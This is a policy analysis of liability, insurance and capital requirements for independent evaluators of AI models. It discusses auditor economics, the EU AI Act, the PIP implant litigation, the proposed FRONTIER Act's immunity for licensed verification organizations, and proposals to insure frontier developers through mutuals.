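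Capital requirements have a different drawback. They can exclude firms that are willing to pay for the risk they create. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million shuts out firms that would willingly have paid the $100,000. The gap is wider for the evaluator. Its expected damage is $500,000 even after careful testing, but it would need $20 million in assets before careful testing was in its financial interest. An organization with $5 million of income might conceivably raise $500,000 but could not raise $20 million. This is a reason to prefer insurance where insurers can tell good testing from bad. Shavell (2005) later took the comparison between insurance and capital requirements further.

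### Why anyone should believe the report

An evaluator's ability to pay for its mistakes could also be useful when nothing has gone wrong, because it gives readers a reason to trust the report.

Economists worked this out for financial auditors, who, like evaluators, are in the awkward position of being paid by the company they examine. In Dye (1993), *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, the fee for an audit reflects both the information in it and the right of people who relied on the company's accounts to claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. That right resembles a financial option because it pays nothing in most years and a lot in a bad one. It is worth more when the auditor is richer.

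Suppose a hospital considering a model that an evaluator has passed sees a 2 percent chance that it will lose $10 million through a negligent report and win in court. Its expected recovery is $60,000 if the evaluator has $3 million and $200,000 if the evaluator has $10 million. The hospital has more reason to accept the richer evaluator's report, and a developer that wants the hospital's business has more reason to pay for that report.

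An evaluator's willingness to put money at risk is also evidence that its testing is careful. If careful testing cuts the chance of a costly miss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, then putting $10 million at risk costs a careful evaluator $50,000 on average and a careless one $200,000. A careful evaluator can therefore make the offer at a price that a careless one would find unattractive. This is useful to readers because they can all understand the size of a bond, while few could judge an evaluator's methods.

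None of this works for readers who have no right to sue, probably including most people who download a free report. Auditors can also put their wealth out of reach. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicts that once auditors can form corporations, the wealthiest will do so and take wealth out of them. A startup that tests AI models could likewise pay its profits to its owners each year and have no money left to meet a claim. That is an argument for a legal minimum instead of a promise. A nonprofit has no owners to pay, but it can still spend the money it would need for a claim.

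DeAngelo (1981) argues in *Auditor size and audit quality* that an auditor has its future fees at stake. Changing auditors is expensive, so an auditor can expect to earn some profit from each existing client for years. This makes it reluctant to offend any one client, but if it gives in to one and the others find out, it may lose them all. A firm with many clients therefore has more to lose by cheating for one of them, and its future profits act as a kind of informal bond.

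Suppose each client is worth $300,000 in future profit, and a developer threatens to leave unless the evaluator softens a finding. Giving in keeps the $300,000, but there is a one-in-five chance that the other clients discover this and leave. An evaluator with ten clients would lose $540,000 on average by giving in, so it should refuse. An evaluator with two clients would lose only $60,000 on average, so it would do better financially by giving in. The evaluator breaks even at six clients.

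AI evaluators have few potential clients. Six companies signed the White House accord, so an evaluator that worked for all of them would only just reach the break-even point. An evaluator like METR, which reported no testing fees in 2024, has donors to lose instead of clients. Donors may be a better safeguard, since they have less interest in a lenient report, but they are not the people who rely on it. Evaluators therefore need something else at stake. In the example, refusing would be cheaper for the evaluator with two clients only if exposure of its dishonesty would cost it another $1.2 million. A bond could put that money at risk, but insurance could not, because policies exclude fraud.

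Higher stakes for auditors also have a drawback. In a model by Deng and Shibano (2012), *Auditors' Liability, Investments and Capital Markets*, greater liability reduces audit failures and makes it cheaper for companies to raise money for new projects, but fewer profitable new investments go ahead. An evaluator that feared ruin might likewise hesitate to clear a safe and useful AI model.

### Certifiers that already need cover

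Certifiers, whose work is close to that of evaluators, already face similar requirements. The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, outside organizations that governments designate to assess high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 9 of *Article 31*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires them to take out "appropriate liability insurance" for this work unless their country assumes the liability or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. The article doesn't specify an amount of coverage.

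The EU AI Act requires assessors of high-risk systems to carry insurance, but this requirement does not cover evaluators of general-purpose models, including the frontier models that METR and its peers test. The Act deals with those models in a separate chapter. *Article 92*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model and the Commission to appoint independent experts to do the work. Under *Article 68*, those experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently. They do not have to be insured, though the Commission could presumably ask for insurance when it hires them.

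ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general international standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires a certifier to be a legal entity that can be held responsible for its certificates. The certifier must also show that it has assessed the risks of its work and has "adequate arrangements (e.g. insurance or reserves)" to cover its liabilities in every field and region where it operates. ISO (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist that India's accreditation body uses for these certifiers, reproduces requirements from both standards. Under the newer standard, a certifier must have insurance or an alternative mechanism that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in an amount proportionate to its clients' annual revenue.

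Under that rule, an evaluator would need cover for personal injury, which Hiscox's American indemnity policy excludes, so it would need different wording or a second policy. The amount of cover would also depend on clients' revenue. The standard gives no ratio, but if an accreditation body settled on 1 percent, an evaluator would need $5 million of cover for a client with revenue of $500 million and $500 million for a client with revenue of $50 billion. Revenue is easy to look up and at least roughly tracks how many people a product can reach, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a small developer can build a model that helps with weapons.

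A note in the standard also limits the liability to be covered, excluding product liability and including only failures to follow the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, during certification. A certifier therefore needs cover for its own failings in the certification work, not for everything a client's AI might do. A rule for evaluators could set the same limit, which would make it cheaper to comply with.

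For AI evaluation itself there are only recommendations. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, wants professional bodies to oversee the people who assess AI. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, which it published, recommends that these bodies require assessors, among other duties, to carry an appropriate level of professional indemnity cover, provided that the insurance market is mature enough to offer it. This condition is sensible, because a rule that nobody could comply with would close the field, but it also means the recommendation has no force until insurers are ready. The Partnership also asks funders to support independent assessors, especially nonprofits, and that funding might help pay the premiums.

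*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts about turning AI assurance into a profession. Its seven recommendations deal with skills, certification, standards and ethics, and none asks assessors to carry insurance or hold capital. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from a Japanese study group, discusses what an auditor should owe if it passes the AI in a self-driving car and the car then crashes. The paper suggests considering either insurance or an exemption from liability, because few people would agree to do audits if the responsibility were too heavy. It treats insurance as protection for auditors, as do most professionals who buy it.

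### Would a court ever make an evaluator pay?

The case for this requirement depends on victims being able to win in court. If courts never held evaluators liable, compulsory insurance would compensate nobody and the threat of damages would not deter careless work. In practice, it is hard to sue an evaluator for missing a danger.

The litigation over PIP's breast implants is the best evidence that a court might hold an evaluator liable anyway. TÜV, the German safety body that inspected PIP, made arguments that an AI evaluator would recognize. It said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves, and that PIP's fraud was undetectable. A French court found it liable in 2013. *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reported that an appeals court cleared TÜV two years later and that hundreds of women had to pay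 back their damages. France's top court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that ruling in 2018.

*French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), a note by the law firm Jones Day, explains the reasoning. A certifier that sees evidence of a problem must take all the steps needed to investigate it. TÜV's side had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. Further investigation might have revealed that the amount of approved gel PIP bought bore no relation to the number of implants it sold. An evaluator might be in a similar position if it certified that it had tested the released version of a model, but the developer's records, which it claimed to have read, showed that customers were receiving a later version.

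French courts continued to disagree about TÜV's liability. The appeals court decision awarding €3,000 to each woman came in February 2021, and a Paris appeals court also found TÜV negligent that May, according to Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021). But TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the 2021 appeal judgments had reached very different results, and the Cour de cassation had to issue four more decisions in the case. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, summarize two 2024 rulings as allowing courts to hold the certifier liable insofar as it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

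The law firm CMS concludes in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that certifiers may be liable to patients and distributors as well as to their clients, and that a client's fraud will not necessarily excuse them if a thorough inspection could have found it. European officials expect liability to affect certifiers' behavior. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2019-6 Rev.5* (2019) advises them that following official guidance is in their interest "also in terms of liability risk." The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced the directive that governed TÜV's work on PIP, bars certifiers from tying their assessors' pay to the results, and bars people who used to work for a manufacturer from assessing it for three years.

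The precedent has limits because the French courts based TÜV's duty to patients on its official role under European law. An evaluator that tests a model under a private contract in California has no such role, although an auditor that signs a report under the Illinois Act comes closer. The 2024 rulings also came eleven years after the first judgment, and by then a small evaluator whose policy limit included its defense costs might have spent the entire limit on lawyers.

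Uncertainty about liability weakens the incentive argument more than its supporters tend to admit. In the example of the $100 million danger, an evaluator with unlimited assets that ran only the basic tests would face a 2 percent chance of a $100 million bill, or an expected cost of $2 million, if victims were sure to recover everything. If victims would recover only a tenth of their losses on average, because they often lose or because the court blames the developer for most of the harm, the expected cost falls to $200,000, and the $400,000 of extra testing again costs more than it saves. No capital requirement, however large, would make the extra tests worthwhile unless victims recovered at least a fifth of their losses on average. A legislature that wanted the incentive to work would therefore need to pair the requirement with a clearer right to sue.

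The lack of judgments against evaluators so far is weak evidence that they face little risk of liability. Lawyers who work for a share of the award have little reason to sue an organization with $3 million, whatever the merits, so small evaluators would probably see few lawsuits even if the law were against them. If the risk of losing in court is tiny, insurers should eventually learn this and charge little for the damages part of the cover, though they would still charge for defending against hopeless claims.

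Claims over a model that escapes its test environment would be easier to win. If three victims had combined repair bills of $1.5 million, a policy with a $2 million limit that paid defense costs in addition to that limit would cover the bills in full. Standard policies mostly exclude or cap such claims, so a requirement aimed at these incidents would have to explicitly require cover for them.

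## The case for shielding evaluators, and the case for insuring developers instead

Evaluators have to plan for lawsuits even if victims would rarely win them. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors could face liability out of proportion to their fees, and suggest a safe harbor in some cases to protect auditors who meet set conditions. A bill in Congress would go further and make some evaluators immune from suits over catastrophes. Other writers would have developers buy insurance instead, so that an insurer with billions of dollars at risk has a reason to get the testing right.

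### Why shield an evaluator

Suppose the illustrative evaluator charges $500,000 to test a model and has $50,000 left after its costs. If it owed a 1 percent share of a $1 billion disaster, it would need the surplus from 200 such jobs to pay the $10 million. A developer with revenue of $5 billion a year takes in that much in less than a day. The developer also built the model and chose to release it, so people who favor a shield would have victims seek compensation from the developer.

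Liability may also drive away the evaluators that could pay damages. A firm with $3 billion in assets risks far more on a dangerous job than a firm with $3 million, but the developer has little reason to pay it a higher fee for the same test. The wealthy firm is therefore the first to decline, which leaves the work to evaluators with few assets to lose. Requiring insurance or capital would exclude many of those too, so a developer legally required to hire an evaluator might find none.

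A shield could also make evaluators more candid. An evaluator that fears a lawsuit has reason to narrow its tests, fill its report with caveats, and avoid the most dangerous subjects. Insurance does not remove that pressure, since policies forbid the evaluator to admit liability without the insurer's consent. If an evaluator can't be sued over an error, it can publish a correction the same day.

These arguments are stronger for some evaluators than others. An evaluator working under a private contract can limit its client's claims against it, but not claims by third parties. An evaluator that the law requires to report dangers to the government has less control over its risk than one that can leave an engagement.

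### The immunity in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would require "very large" AI developers to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. Very large developers are those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. An IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for its models' benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

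In return, an IVO would be immune from suit under federal and state law over "all claims for loss" connected with a catastrophic risk that materialized in a model it had assessed. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage.

An IVO would be immune as long as it held a license when it made the assessment, even if it tested carelessly and ignored its own approved plan. Losing the license afterward would not restore the victims' right to sue. An ordinary safe harbor would require the evaluator to have followed a recognized standard.

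The one exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a US law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Recklessness is not enough under this definition, which requires that someone intentionally act to achieve a wrongful purpose, know that there is no legal or factual justification, and disregard a known or obvious risk so great that the harm will very probably outweigh the benefit. Victims must prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one. They would lose automatically if the IVO had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance.

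Victims would also struggle to get evidence. They could not demand the IVO's records until the court had ruled on any early motion to dismiss, so they would have to build their claim from public information. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of each assessment report, but it may redact trade secrets and details of its safeguards, which are the passages most likely to show what the IVO knew.

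Because the exception covers only death and serious injury, the bill leaves no remedy against an IVO for financial loss or property damage alone, however bad its conduct. Suppose an IVO knowingly certifies a false report to keep a client, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property without hurting anyone. The owners could sue the developer, whose liability the bill does not remove, but not the IVO.

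Oddly, the $1 billion threshold means that an IVO whose negligence led to $900 million of property damage could lose everything it owned in court, while one whose negligence led to $1.1 billion could lose nothing. Lawyers would dispute cases near the threshold, because the immunity applies when a catastrophic risk materializes, and an IVO could argue that one had materialized even if, by luck, the damage stopped at $900 million.

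An IVO would still need insurance for the smaller losses that evaluators cause. The three organizations with combined repair bills of $1.5 million after a model escaped a test could sue the IVO, and so could a developer whose secrets it had leaked. Unless their contract prevented it, the developer could also sue over a false alarm, because no catastrophe would have occurred. The bill therefore removes the lawsuits that might punish an IVO for being too lenient but keeps those that might punish it for being too strict.

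### Losing the license

The bill relies on licensing to counteract this. The Commerce Department's rules would have to provide for revoking an IVO's license if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. To keep the license, the IVO would need to show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that it was not at fault because the developer had failed to make them.

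This is much harsher than negligence law. A competent IVO that missed a danger no reasonable test would have found could defend itself in court, but it would still lose its license. The safest course for an IVO is to report every weakness it can think of and recommend a correction for each. That would offset the incentive to write reassuring reports, but it would also make reports longer and the serious findings harder to spot.

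The strength of the threat depends on what a license is worth. In the earlier example, the license would have to be worth about $26.7 million for the extra $400,000 of testing to pay for itself. An evaluator with income of $5 million and a 10 percent profit margin would take 53 years to earn that much profit. A nonprofit's staff might value the organization's survival and count its entire income as at stake, in which case a little over five years' income would be enough.

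An IVO may not knowingly misstate or omit anything material in a report. But the fines in the same section, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to developers. An IVO that lied would face loss of its license and perhaps prosecution under the general federal law against false statements to the government. The bill sets no fine that would take away what the IVO earned from the lie.

The bill's list of licensing rules covers conflicts of interest, funding sources, testing methods and staff qualifications, but not whether the IVO could pay for a mistake. The Commerce Department might be able to add a capital or insurance condition under its power to make other rules "reasonably necessary" for the licensing system. It would have little reason to require cover against catastrophes when hardly anyone could bring a claim, but a modest requirement to cover leaks and escaped models would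 make sense.

### Specialists and annual auditors outside the shield

Small evaluators might not get the immunity. An IVO has to assess a developer's whole system of safeguards and governance, which requires a large staff. The bill lets IVOs subcontract parts of the work to organizations with specialized expertise, and a small group that knows how to test whether a model helps with pathogens would fit that role well.

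A subcontractor must "stand in the place of the retaining IVO" and comply with every obligation that applies to the IVO for that work. It could argue that this also gives it the IVO's immunity. The text better supports the opposite reading, since the heading mentions only obligations and the immunity belongs to an IVO that held a license. Under that reading, the only evaluator that victims of a disaster could sue might be the subcontractor with $3 million.

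A careful subcontractor would ask the IVO to promise to cover such claims. But the IVO is immune from all claims for loss "relating to" the catastrophe, and a court could read that as barring the subcontractor from enforcing the promise. One added sentence would fix this, either by extending the immunity to subcontractors or by preserving their right to enforce their contracts with the IVO.

Annual auditors have an even weaker claim to protection. Separately from the IVO system, the bill requires every developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, under conditions very similar to those in Illinois. These auditors need no license and would receive no immunity for this work.

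| | Licensed IVO | IVO's subcontractor | Annual auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Judges whether safeguards are adequate | Does specialized parts of the IVO's assessment | Checks whether the developer follows its framework |
| Needs a license | Yes | No | No |
| Immune from catastrophe suits | Yes, with one exception | Unclear, probably not | No |
| Fine for a knowingly false report | None in the bill | None in the bill | None in the bill |
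| Must hold insurance or capital | No | No | No |

An IVO that assesses a very large developer's model and also does that developer's annual audit might be protected for both jobs, since the immunity covers all claims over a catastrophe involving a model the IVO had assessed. That gives IVOs an advantage over other auditors in competing for the largest clients.

The bill has six sponsors, three from each party, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an entry on a legislation-tracking site, the bill was introduced on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day. The entry listed no further action as of September 9. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

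They may also have to explain the immunity to colleagues who have not noticed it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, describes the licensing, subcontracting and penalties in the IVO section but does not mention the immunity.

### State schemes that protect the developer

Some states have instead considered using legal protection to reward developers that agree to outside checks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several of these plans. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they wrongfully harm, if they met standards set by an accredited private organization. It failed in the 2026 session. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed the bill, has turned the idea into model legislation for other states.

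Connecticut did pass a law, which creates a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs. A company they certify gets help in court but not complete protection from liability. Because that benefit goes to the company, the evaluator is in a worse position than under the FRONTIER Act. Victims who find it harder to win against the company have more reason to sue the evaluator.

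Suppose a certificate halves the damages victims can expect from a developer. The victims would still have a claim against the evaluator whose careless work produced it, if a court found that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. An evaluator joining such a pilot should therefore find out how the law treats claims against IVOs and whether its own insurance covers them.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers related to outside audits of catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the act's targets. A voluntary program such as Connecticut's appears to impose no obligation on developers, so it might survive. A state could probably also require evaluators to carry insurance, since the ban covers only obligations on developers.

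Supporters see protection and insurance as ways to encourage developers to take part. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks because the stakes are so high. For harm to people and property, it prefers a voluntary system that attracts companies through market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A certificate that reduces a developer's liability is an obvious way for that to happen, especially if the developer picks the certifier.

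### Insurers in place of developer-paid checkers

An Institute for Law & AI essay objects that, under the IVO plans it describes, developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them, so a strict IVO risks losing clients to a lenient one. The essay proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would then assess the danger and have to pay if its assessment is wrong.

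Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can point to safeguards against this conflict. The government receives an IVO's report at the same time as the developer, so the developer cannot suppress a bad one. The Commerce Department may order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, and it would write rules on conflicts of interest. The bill bars developers from tying an annual auditor's pay to the results, but it has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their pay to the department's rules.

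In the same example, the evaluator with $3 million had no financial reason to do the extra tests. But the tests would save $1.5 million on average for an insurer that had to pay the full $100 million if the harm occurred, so the insurer would be willing to pay for them. The evaluator's wealth would not matter, because the insurer would decide how much testing to buy.

Insuring developers works only if victims can win claims against them. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft report on frontier models, that insurance without liability will probably not make companies bear the costs they cause. If victims recovered only a tenth of their losses on average, the extra tests would save the insurer $150,000, less than they cost, so it would not buy them. The tests would break even if victims recovered about 27 percent.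 Laws that shield developers from liability can therefore weaken an insurance scheme, while shielding evaluators does not change the insurer's incentive to buy tests.

### Trout's mandate

Trout has the most detailed proposal for requiring developers to carry insurance. He thinks a mandate would achieve little if it covered many AI companies and many kinds of harm, set limits of about $100 million, and let insurers write their own exclusions. He expects that insurers would compete for this business but put little effort into understanding catastrophes, which they would exclude if they could. The largest companies would insure themselves through pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

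A developer could technically satisfy an insurance rule with a pure captive, an insurer it owns, but it would still be risking its own money, and nobody with different interests would examine the model. Trout compares allowing captives to letting companies hold a minimum amount of assets instead, and he thinks either would sacrifice most of the benefit of requiring insurance.

His preferred mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and to specific catastrophic risks. Each developer would need a coverage limit of roughly $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or widespread failures of AI agents. Developers could not use pure captives, and insurers would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best.

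Trout does not expect ordinary insurers to offer this. From conversations with them, he thinks a few might sell coverage with limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that coverage much beyond $500 million would be unavailable. He therefore wants policymakers to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they do not. Such an association is a pool that the government can force insurance companies to join. It would probably charge developers more than a mutual would, and it would not return surpluses to them.

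At 6 to 10 percent of the limit, the premium for a $2 billion policy would be $120 million to $200 million a year, though a mutual might charge less. For a developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold, with average AI spending of $3.3 billion a year, the premium would equal 4 to 6 percent of that spending. For one at the bottom of the bill's "large" category, with average spending of $333 million, it would equal 36 to 60 percent. Trout suggests that if the mandate reached smaller developers, the required cover could grow with their activity.

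Other proposals also involve a mutual. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making each frontier developer partly responsible for its rivals' catastrophic failures. Developers might then set up a mutual to protect themselves, as many of the largest US law firms did even though they compete and could buy commercial cover. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, expects a mutual that puts developers' own money at risk to enforce standards, have peers review incidents, and pool safety research.

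### Working for the insurer

Under this arrangement, an evaluator would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill for its next contract. The insurer would choose the evaluator and set the scope of the tests, and it could refuse to cover a developer that denied access. Because the insurer would lose money if the evaluator missed a danger, it would prefer a cautious report to a flattering one. The developer would have more to fear from false alarms, which could raise its premium or, if cover were compulsory, leave it unable to operate.

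The evaluator's legal risk would also change, because an insurer that had paid $2 billion to victims might try to recover some of it from the evaluator whose report it relied on. Unlike strangers hurt by the model, the insurer would have a contract with the evaluator and experienced lawyers. But it would gain little by pursuing $3 million, and it could agree in advance to waive the claim in return for a lower fee. Victims could still sue the evaluator directly unless the law prevented it.

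One way to prevent it is channeling liability, which Trout suggests. This means making one party exclusively liable, as lawmakers did for nuclear power. He recommends it mainly to concentrate insurance where it is needed and reduce premiums. If the law made the developer exclusively liable for a catastrophe, evaluators would also be shielded, and victims would have an insured defendant to sue.

The table below assumes a $5 billion disaster whose victims win full damages. The developer can pay $2 billion from its own assets, and the evaluator has $3 million, plus a $5 million policy where the law requires one. The table ignores legal costs and assumes that each policy covers the loss.

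| Rule | Paid to victims | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator must carry $5 million of insurance | $2.008 billion | 40.2% |
| Evaluator immune, developer uninsured | $2 billion | 40% |
| Evaluator immune, developer insured for $2 billion | $4 billion | 80% |

For losses this large, the evaluator's money makes almost no difference to victims, which weakens the compensation argument for making small evaluators insure against catastrophes. The argument is stronger for smaller losses. In the earlier case, where a model sent $20 million to the wrong places, Trout's mandate would not apply because the harm was not catastrophic. If the developer could not pay, the businesses would again depend on the evaluator's policy and assets, which together got them $6.5 million.

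Small evaluators might not get much work from a mutual. Trout's model for a specialized insurer is American Nuclear Insurers, which keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and regularly inspects power plants itself. He also suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual. These engineers would understand the AI models, but they would be inspecting their employers' rivals and would eventually return to their own companies. An insurer that wanted independent evidence would have reason to hire outside evaluators as well, but the mandate would not require it to.

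The public might also learn less, because an evaluator's report to an insurer is a business document that both the insurer and the developer could want to keep private. The FRONTIER Act would at least require developers to publish redacted reports. A legislature that chose the insurance route would need to add a similar requirement and a way for evaluators to warn the government of imminent danger.

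### Who owns the insurer

A mutual brings back part of the conflict that the Institute for Law & AI wants to remove, because the developers would own the insurer that checks them. If six developers shared losses equally, a $2 billion payout caused by one of them would cost it $333 million and the other five $1.67 billion together, so each has a strong interest in strict tests for its rivals. But all six would save money and time if the tests were easier for everyone, and they would vote on the mutual's rules.

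Trout recognizes a version of this problem. If courts judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, a single insurer has less reason to fund research that raises the industry's standard, since higher standards would expose its members to more claims. He prefers strict liability, which does not depend on the industry's standard. Outside directors and a requirement to use independent evaluators would also help.

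If developers needed cover to operate and only one insurer sold it, that insurer could stop a developer from building frontier models by refusing to cover it, without necessarily involving a regulator or court. Rivals on the mutual's board might want to keep a newcomer out. The joint underwriting association would reduce this danger if lawmakers required it to cover any qualifying developer, but it would then have to cover some that it considered unsafe.

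Insurers might also lobby against stronger liability laws, because they pay when victims win. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people push in the other direction and that courts in many places award more when a defendant is insured. He also cites a study that found little evidence that insurers influenced the big changes to US liability law in the 1970s and 1980s. This reply is less reassuring for a mutual insurer, since its owners would include some of the world's richest companies, which can lobby for themselves.

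Another worry is that governments would leave safety to insurers and never develop their own expertise. Trout agrees that this is a serious concern but notes that private and public regulation can support each other. For example, insurers promoted airbags and then lobbied the government to require them.

### Combining them

Policymakers need not choose between licensing evaluators and insuring developers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that insurers' most basic problem is that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It recommends licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), which could give insurers that information. A 2026 opinion article in Fortune supporting the FRONTIER Act likewise predicts that verification will allow insurance markets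 to emerge.

If an insurer priced a developer's policy using a careless IVO report and then paid out $2 billion after a catastrophe, the FRONTIER Act would bar it from suing the IVO unless a court found a way around the words "all claims for loss." The insurer could protect itself by paying for its own tests or refusing to rely on IVOs it distrusted. Developers would then have a reason to hire IVOs that insurers trusted, which would be a useful check on evaluators protected from lawsuits.

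The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs without requiring developers to carry insurance. The very large developers it covers may have enough money to pay for many disasters, but the bill defines them by revenue and spending, not assets, and a company can spend $10 billion on AI while losing money. Adding Trout's $2 billion requirement for those developers would give people who lose their claim against the IVO a better chance of collecting from the developer or its insurer.

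## Whether insurers would cover a missed catastrophic risk

An insurance requirement only works if insurers will sell the cover. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer a developer more than a few hundred million dollars of cover against catastrophes. An evaluator would ask for much less, perhaps $5 million, but many insurers spent 2025 and 2026 preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

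### Berliner's criteria

Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to businesses' use of generative AI. In its summary, it names three main problems: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how little insurers know about their customers' AI. It calls its ratings subjective. The table applies the same criteria to a policy that covers an evaluator for missing a danger.

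| Criterion | A $5 million policy covering a missed danger |
|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Mostly met: the evaluator does not intend the miss, though a criminal may intend the harm |
| The largest loss is bearable | Met for one policy, because the limit caps it |
| The average loss is predictable | Partly met: a catastrophe would use up the whole limit |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Not met |
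| The insurer knows enough about the customer | Doubtful, since developers' secrets surround the work |
| The premium is adequate and affordable | Depends on whether claims arrive together |
| The limit is acceptable | Met for the evaluator, but far too low for its victims |
| Cover fits public policy | Met for negligence |
| The law permits cover and is clear | Permitted, but courts have not settled what evaluators owe to strangers |

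The size of a catastrophe has little effect on what an insurer pays once losses exceed the policy limit. The AI losses that CSIS lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer with a $5 million limit can ignore the top of that range, because it pays the same $5 million for a $1 billion disaster as for a $100 billion one. Its average yearly cost is roughly the chance of a successful claim times $5 million, plus the cost of defending claims that fail.

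The chance of a claim is much harder to estimate. Suppose thirty evaluators had each worked for three years without a claim, or 90 years in total. If the true chance were 3.3 percent a year, a clean record like that would still occur about one time in twenty. The record is therefore consistent with a 3.3 percent chance, which implies an average cost of $165,000 a year for a $5 million policy, and with a 0.1 percent chance, which implies $5,000.

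Even a longer record would go out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so using a test that was adequate for one year's models may be careless the next year. CSIS also cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers cannot evaluate the newest models because developers restrict access and the public benchmarks have become too easy. Without examining a model, an insurer can hardly judge whether a competent evaluator would have found the danger.

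These are reasons for insurers to charge more, and perhaps to start with a low limit, but they do not rule out cover. Insurers have priced dangerous technologies on little evidence before. Trout and colleagues describe the pricing of American nuclear power insurance as remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very little data.

### Fifty policies and one flaw

Insurers can bear uncertain losses because their customers usually have bad years at different times. Suppose an insurer sells fifty evaluators a $5 million policy each, and each evaluator has a 1 percent chance per year of a claim for the full limit. The insurer will pay $2.5 million in an average year. If the claims are independent, they will total more than $20 million about once in 6,900 years.

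Now suppose that a single flaw would trigger all fifty claims, and that the chance of this happening is the same 1 percent each year. The average cost is still $2.5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $250 million in the remaining year.

The price changes too. Under European solvency rules, an insurer should be able to survive the worst year in 200. If it sets aside enough money for that, beyond its average cost, and its investors want a 10 percent yearly return on the money, the price has to cover that return.

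| | Independent claims | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Chance of paying more than $20 million in a year | 0.015% | 1% |
| Worst year in 200 | $15 million | $250 million |
| Price per policy, before expenses | $75,000 | $545,000 |

Each evaluator's risk is the same in both columns, but an evaluator with an income of $5 million would spend 1.5 percent of it on the first policy and 11 percent on the second.

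A small amount of correlation may be more dangerous than a large amount, because it is easier to overlook. If a shared flaw accounted for only a tenth of each evaluator's risk, the worst year in 200 would still cost $15 million, and the insurer could reasonably charge close to the lower price. But it would face a $250 million bill about once in a thousand years. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI site, cites the insurers that guaranteed mortgage-based securities before 2008. They could not properly assess what they were guaranteeing, and some needed bailouts when the losses hit all at once.

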